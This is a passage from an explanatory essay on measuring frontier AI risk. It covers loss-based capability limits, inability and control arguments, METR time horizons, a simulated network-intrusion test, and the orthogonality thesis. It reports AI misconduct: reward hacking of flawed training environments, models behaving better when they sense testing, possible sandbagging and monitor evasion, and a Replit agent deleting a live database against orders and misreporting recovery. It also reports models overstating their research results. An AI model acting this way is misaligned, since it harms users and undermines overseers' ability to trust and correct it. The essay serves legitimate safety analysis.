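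OpenAI also plotted loss against date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis. Until somebody publishes one, published scaling laws remain the best evidence on how loss depends on compute, though they describe models much smaller than those in OpenAI's chart.

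Loss and capability can speed up at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed over the next year and a half. The loss began falling about seven times faster in 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the index.

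In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's capability trend separately. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that each change may mark when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. The data are sparse, but the explanation fits a period in which OpenAI's scores rose much faster while its loss stayed almost level.

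### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), whose early scaling law Hoffmann and colleagues revised, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. He agreed that companies must not let AI systems build ever more capable successors without human oversight. He also called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

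One is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison that Kaplan made between four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
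| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss indicates a minimum level of ability, but a high loss doesn't indicate a maximum. Loss is therefore poorly suited to a safety limit, which is meant to guarantee that a model's abilities don't exceed some level.

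Anthropic's own models give a more mixed picture. 机器之心 reports these figures, on Anthropic's separate loss scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
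| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models follow the OpenAI pattern, gaining 10.5 points at the same loss. Among the seven models from 2026, however, a lower loss goes with a higher score except for the August model, which scored slightly below Opus 5.5. Loss seems to rank models quite well when one company trains them within a few months of each other, presumably with similar methods after pretraining. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because almost everything about the models improved over the same months.

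How much a limit on loss would miss therefore depends on what developers do after pretraining. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, larger than the 16.4 points between Fable 5 and Anthropic's November model. The scale is built from benchmark results, so its points don't measure equal steps in ability, but a limit that misses a difference of that size is a weak limit on capability.

Developers also cannot tell from loss which abilities a model will have. They may be able to forecast next year's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a bank. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Pachocki's admission about the 0.68 to 0.7 window is consistent with this.

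### Comparing and manipulating the numbers

Anthropic's 0.225 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. Each company tests on its own data and uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the other cuts it into 300, the loss per token is 0.75. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a common limit on loss per token much earlier.

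An easy solution is to divide by characters instead. Both models in the example then have a loss of 0.225 per character. OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim that they could easily make such an adjustment and that they had not proposed a specific rule.

Tokenizers can also distort comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, the flat part of the curve may understate progress, because larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Kaplan's four OpenAI models all came after the switch.

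Different test data are a harder problem. Companies are unlikely to give rivals their private code, and a public test set may end up in somebody's training data. Loss on one kind of text is also an imperfect guide to loss on another. A model that has trained on a lot of code similar to OpenAI's could do better on this test without improving at biology. Chance also affects results on a small test set. The 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 may be due to chance, though Kaplan's argument depends only on their losses being roughly equal.

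Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could raise the loss on purpose. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. 机器之心 lists changing that schedule among the ways to report a higher loss without harming the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. Others include adding further training objectives and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing. A company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

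Stein-Perlman made the same objection on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that sabotage on a known data set would be trivial. Catching it would probably require inspectors with access to the training process, which would remove much of the simplicity of using a single number.

### Why a limit on loss could favour reinforcement learning

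The third drawback Kaplan describes is that developers who honestly keep pretraining within the limit can still take a smaller, cheaper model and apply much more reinforcement learning to it. They could even move some ordinary text prediction into this later stage, where the limit would not count it.

Kaplan thinks this could make models less safe. 机器之心 explains that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw, and more training strengthens the habit. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent alignment incidents. Kaplan's impression from several generations of Claude is that models with stronger pretraining more readily learn what alignment training is meant to teach.

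As preliminary evidence, Kaplan published scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that went through the same round of later training. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so its good result may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining, whereas the disputed policy would vary the amount of reinforcement learning. It therefore gives some reason to think that stronger pretraining isn't harmful in itself, but provides little evidence of how much worse heavy reinforcement learning would be.

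Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models with lower loss could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had also become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan responds that better pretraining also improves the models doing the monitoring. It may make them better at interpreting what they see, but that is less reassuring when the reasoning is never written down.

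The two companies agree that both training stages can create risks, but disagree about which stage's risks a limit would increase. A limit that covered the finished model as well as its pretraining would remove most of the incentive to shift effort from one stage to the other. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" is broad enough to allow such a limit.

### From capability to danger

Even a perfect capability score would not measure what a system tries to do or what it can access. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss cannot predict how an agent will behave once somebody gives it access to other software. FLOP and the capabilities index cannot predict this either. O'Shei would base limits on tests of whether agents complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments.

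Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it when deciding whether a model below 10^25 FLOP belongs in the higher-risk class. These criteria are more closely related to danger than compute is, but applying them requires judgement, and a developer can't calculate most of them before training.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measurements. Faisal describes them as a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents similar measures of how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company uses its compute. Lorica argues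 that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

Of these, the tests of whether a model can evade monitors come closest to measuring danger directly, because the outcome depends on the safeguards as well as the model. They still measure capability rather than propensity. They would also have to cover unreleased models, since the lowest point on Anthropic's curve belongs to a model already in use inside the company. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators based there, with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would give those evaluators time to test it.

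## Capability as an upper limit on harm

A system that cannot break into a bank will not break into one, even if it is hostile. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could write a few plausible paragraphs and little else, so people didn't need to know anything about its goals to be confident that it would not cause a catastrophe.

In the formula for expected harm, capability sets an upper limit. The chance of an attempt can't be more than 1, so the chance of a successful attack can't be more than the chance that the system's best attempt would succeed. If that chance is one in a million, even a system that attacked at every opportunity would succeed only about once in a million opportunities.

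### The inability argument

Developers can use this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where they plan to use it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call it an inability argument. In outline:

1. A system cannot cause a harm that it is unable to cause.
2. Tests can show what a system is unable to do.
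3. Below some level of capability, a system's goals therefore do not matter.

For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. An argument that relies on monitoring or restricted access to prevent the harm counts as a control argument instead.

Nobody can safely test whether a system would succeed in building a biological weapon, so testers use "proxy tasks", which are safer and usually much easier. Clymer and colleagues consider, among other dangers, a system that copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has significant resources. Their example of a proxy task is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A system that can't open an account presumably can't support itself online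 either, but one that can may still be a long way from earning a living. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains how a developer could use such a framework to make an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it crosses none of the framework's capability thresholds.

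OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion depends on whether the model would choose to attack.

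The companies also need a rule for unclear results. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it prepared safeguards on that basis. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. For an inability argument, this approach rightly requires the developer to prove that the model lacks the ability.

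### What tests can miss

One success shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it can't takes many failures. If a model fails all 12 attempts at a task, the result doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 in about one of every 20 such tests. Lowering that limit to 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts, tools and inference compute that the testers used.

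Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on examples of people completing the proxy task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But the testers may have too few examples, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one the people used. A sufficiently advanced system might also hide its abilities or resist the fine-tuning.

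If a system can hide its capabilities by failing tests on purpose, testers have to know something about its goals before they can trust the results. This weakens the argument, which was supposed to apply regardless of the system's goals. The argument still holds for systems too weak to deceive their testers, so it is most reliable for the least dangerous systems.

A model can also gain abilities after testing. Users may invent better scaffolds, or the system may learn from its work. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers can watch for such improvements and withdraw the system if they have kept its weights secure. Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights.

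Their main answer to these problems is a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task, and the developer claims the model can't do the real task only if it fails at much easier ones. GPT-2 has an enormous margin. For a current model, the developer also needs to know how quickly better methods could eliminate the margin.

### Many copies and simple mistakes

A test of one agent doesn't show what a million agents could do. Suppose each fraudulent email an AI system writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deceiving its reader. A single email is almost harmless, but a million would deceive about 100 people. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what the parts of a deployment could do together as well as alone.

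Extra copies help less with work that is hard to divide. A thousand agents can solve a thousand separate mathematics problems, but they can't easily share the job of repairing a program in which each fix reveals the next fault. Copies can cooperate on a single hard task, as the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did, but each of those agents was already a strong mathematician. For weak systems, the main danger of running many copies is probably harm that consists of many small, separate acts, such as fraud and spam.

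Some serious accidents take no skill. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, apologised and promised to keep live databases separate from those used in development.

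The accident technically fits the rule that a system can only cause harms it is capable of causing, since the agent was able to delete a database, but so is almost any program with the right permissions. Tests for catastrophic capabilities cover difficult things that a system might do on purpose, and a system can fail every such test and still destroy a company's records by mistake. In such cases, the system's access limits the harm it can do.

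Simple methods can be enough for a break-in too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies, including OpenAI and Google, got into real-world systems, mostly by basic methods. A developer who tested only for sophisticated attacks would have missed this.

### How fast the limit rises

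METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, which serves as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

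In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

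At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If a developer's model has a tenth of the horizon that a dangerous task requires, the developer can expect a new model to reach that horizon in about 12 months. At the older rate, it would have taken nearly two years.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift a forecast by only a little over four months, the time horizons take to grow by a factor of 2.3. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, that could also affect the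 doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

Individual estimates can be very rough. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

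A time horizon is not itself a limit on harm. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A success rate below 50% also doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. How much repetition helps depends on the task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

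### The Zero Energy network test

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen how quickly a capability limit can change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation without the deliberately planted attack route that the earlier network had. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built Zero Energy with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

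The results appeared on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

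OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Within five months, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time without human help. A developer who measured Sol's margin of safety on this network that summer would have had very little time to use that margin.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started in roughly the position of an attacker who was already inside the network but had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users.

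The missing security team may matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws (100% against 85%) but hardly better at evading detection (52% against 51%).

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was a different target with an easier starting point, so the two findings are compatible. But treating Irregular's result as proof that the model could not compromise a hardened network would have been overconfident.

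The institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and says that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failure is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the Astra models' success is that they have it. The institute also concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

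### Uneven abilities

A model that can compromise a company network may still be poor at other difficult work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a new method of training language models after pretraining. The test compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to run experiments, but no internet access.

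Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and overstated their results in their reports. Owen and Bye discovered this only by checking the work closely. Testers who trusted such reports would overestimate what a model can do.

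GPT-6 Astra did not match the human result, even though it had probably seen the paper during training. The same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The institute and Epoch AI used very different scales, and Epoch AI's test covers just one invention. Still, the results suggest that a model can fail at research and be skilled at hacking, so developers have to show that a model is incapable of each kind of harm separately.

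This may be partly because a computer can check whether an attack or a program has worked, which makes hacking and programming skills easier to improve through reinforcement learning. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

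A model that can't do a whole job can still speed it up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment. If the estimate is roughly right, an argument that a model is too limited to enable dangerous research has to cover what people and AI systems can do together, as well as what a model can invent alone.

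### When inability no longer holds

An AI system's capability limits the harm it can cause but doesn't show that the harm will happen. The Astra models attacked Zero Energy because the institute told them to, so their success isn't evidence that they would attack a network unprompted, or that OpenAI's safeguards would let a criminal direct them to. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The report came before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and attackers may need time to adopt new tools, but it shows that attacks don't automatically increase as fast as the ability to carry them out.

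Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer needs reasons other than limited capability to think it safe. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still got through, and each success now gives an attacker a more capable assistant than before. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts a more permissive version to approved security specialists.

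These safeguards support a control argument. Like an inability argument, it can fail if the system becomes more capable, because the system may then be able to get around the safeguards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both kinds of argument will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers would then have to show that a system able to cause a catastrophe reliably behaves as intended, which would require knowing its goals.

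## Whether high intelligence restricts a system's goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the term in geometry for lines at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and a possible agent at almost every point. If he is right, developers cannot assume that their most capable models will have good goals just because they are intelligent.

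Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He thinks a very intelligent system could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Few of the goals that people worry about fall under these exceptions.

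### Possible, buildable or likely

People use the thesis to support claims of very different strength:

| Claim about a highly intelligent system with a harmful goal | Argument that needs the claim |
|---|---|
| It could exist | Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour |
| People could build it | Somebody might create one, on purpose or by mistake |
| Ordinary training would probably produce it | Disaster is likely unless training methods improve |

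Bostrom claims only that such a system could exist. In a footnote, he adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be difficult in practice. The possibility is enough to answer the argument that safety work is unnecessary because a clever machine will work out right and wrong for itself, but it doesn't show that AI will probably turn against people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

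### Beliefs and desires

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The belief that it will rain makes people take umbrellas only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a system could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, without gaining a new final goal.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone can't motivate action. A system might have a desire strong enough to override any beliefs that do motivate, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

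Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with no concern for pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner who might, for example, be very good at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays. Bostrom focuses on this kind of ability because it matters most for predicting what a system will do.

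### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's intelligence score.
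- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has observed, done and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
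- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Suppose there are only two environments, with unrealistically short descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, which give them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.006, or about 0.106. An agent that expects 0.2 and 1.0 scores only about 0.056, although it performs perfectly in the more complex environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score for the same reason.

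Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offer the score as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

The rewards come from the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the best guess would be zero or two, since each is wrong three-quarters of the time. An agent that learns well will do well in both versions. It would also do well whether its environment rewarded making paperclips or melting them down.

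A high score therefore shows that an agent can pursue many goals set by others, but it doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody set a goal. A system that ignored the rewards and worked on its own project would score badly, however cleverly it did so.

### Plugging a goal into a problem-solver

AIXI, a mathematical ideal, is the agent with the highest possible intelligence score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, and that AIXI's method works the same way for every such signal.

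AIXI is impossible to build, and even its computable approximations would need enormous computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an agent like AIXI some goal G and asking it to design a machine that would achieve G in the real world. If the agent could succeed, such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies that it can exist has to believe that a highly motivated society would fail to design an efficient machine with that goal, even with a million years to do it.

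*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025) objects to the use of AIXI because AIXI measures simplicity relative to a reference computer, and changing that computer can make it perform arbitrarily well or badly. The paper concludes that intelligence is inseparable from the machine that embodies it. This dependence on the computer is a serious problem for a universal scale of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice can change how agents rank. But it would restrict goals only if some goals had no machine suited to them.

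To show that people could build such systems, Armstrong imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Developers could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would pursue G with superhuman skill. The argument depends on the oracle's answers being accurate. If only systems with certain goals could become that good at prediction, the oracle might distort its answers to serve those goals.

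Armstrong concedes that his arguments make the buildable version of the thesis more likely but don't prove it. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that they have to work on a system's goals as well as its intelligence.

He also mentions scientists, who have ranged morally from the humanitarian Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), cites a contrary observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Neither observation is much evidence about machines. Humans have similar brains and grow up among other people, so intelligence and decency could go together in humans for reasons that don't apply to AI.

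### Whether an intelligent system would reconsider its goals

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like a human's but greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal it already has. According to the paper, humans can reconsider their goals, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

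Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the system can have the first two thoughts but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could have all of these thoughts. It could fully understand that killing humans causes suffering, but this would affect its choices only if it cared about suffering. For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider switching to protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals would be how many paperclips would result from each,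 so it should nearly always keep its present goal.

Sometimes the best way for a system to achieve its current goal is to adopt a different one. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI tells a system whose goal is to maximize paperclips to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It promises a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the system agrees and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the system refuses. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this against a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. These cases do not refute a weaker version, in which each combination of goal and intelligence level is compatible with some environment.

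People sometimes change their minds about what matters in life without being threatened. Dung suggests that the closest human equivalents of final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Alternatively, intelligence and goals might be connected in humans but not in AI. Both are possible, but neither rules out an AI whose goals are as open to change as a person's.

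Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. By that definition, a brilliant planner with a terrible goal would not be fully intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. The Astra models didn't need good judgement about goals to break into the AI Security Institute's simulated network. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

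### Whether moral truth would motivate a machine

Häggström's paperclip maker judges outcomes only by paperclips. Moral realists believe there is also an objective standard, by which some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

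Häggström points out that moral realism would restrict a system's goals only if a sufficiently intelligent system could also discover the moral truth, and knowing it compelled the system to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers call the link between moral judgement and motivation "moral internalism".

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, so at most 41% favoured both. Dung expects the overlap to be smaller, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

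Dung argues that even strong internalism would offer little protection, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics but feel no motivation to behave well. They deny only that this professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They could say the same of an AI that declares killing wrong and then kills everybody to make paperclips.

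A defender of moral realism could answer that real understanding of morality takes more than writing good papers about it, and that a superintelligence would surely have it. Bostrom replies that this understanding might require a faculty other than skill at planning, and that a system could be very powerful without it. Häggström admits that his own argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

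He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't give it a probability of zero. Someone who gave it a one in five chance of being true could reduce their estimate of the danger from bad goals by up to a fifth. The reduction might be smaller, because objective morality might not favour humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom raised the possibility, in a later book, that if pleasure were all that mattered, a moral superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produced more of it.

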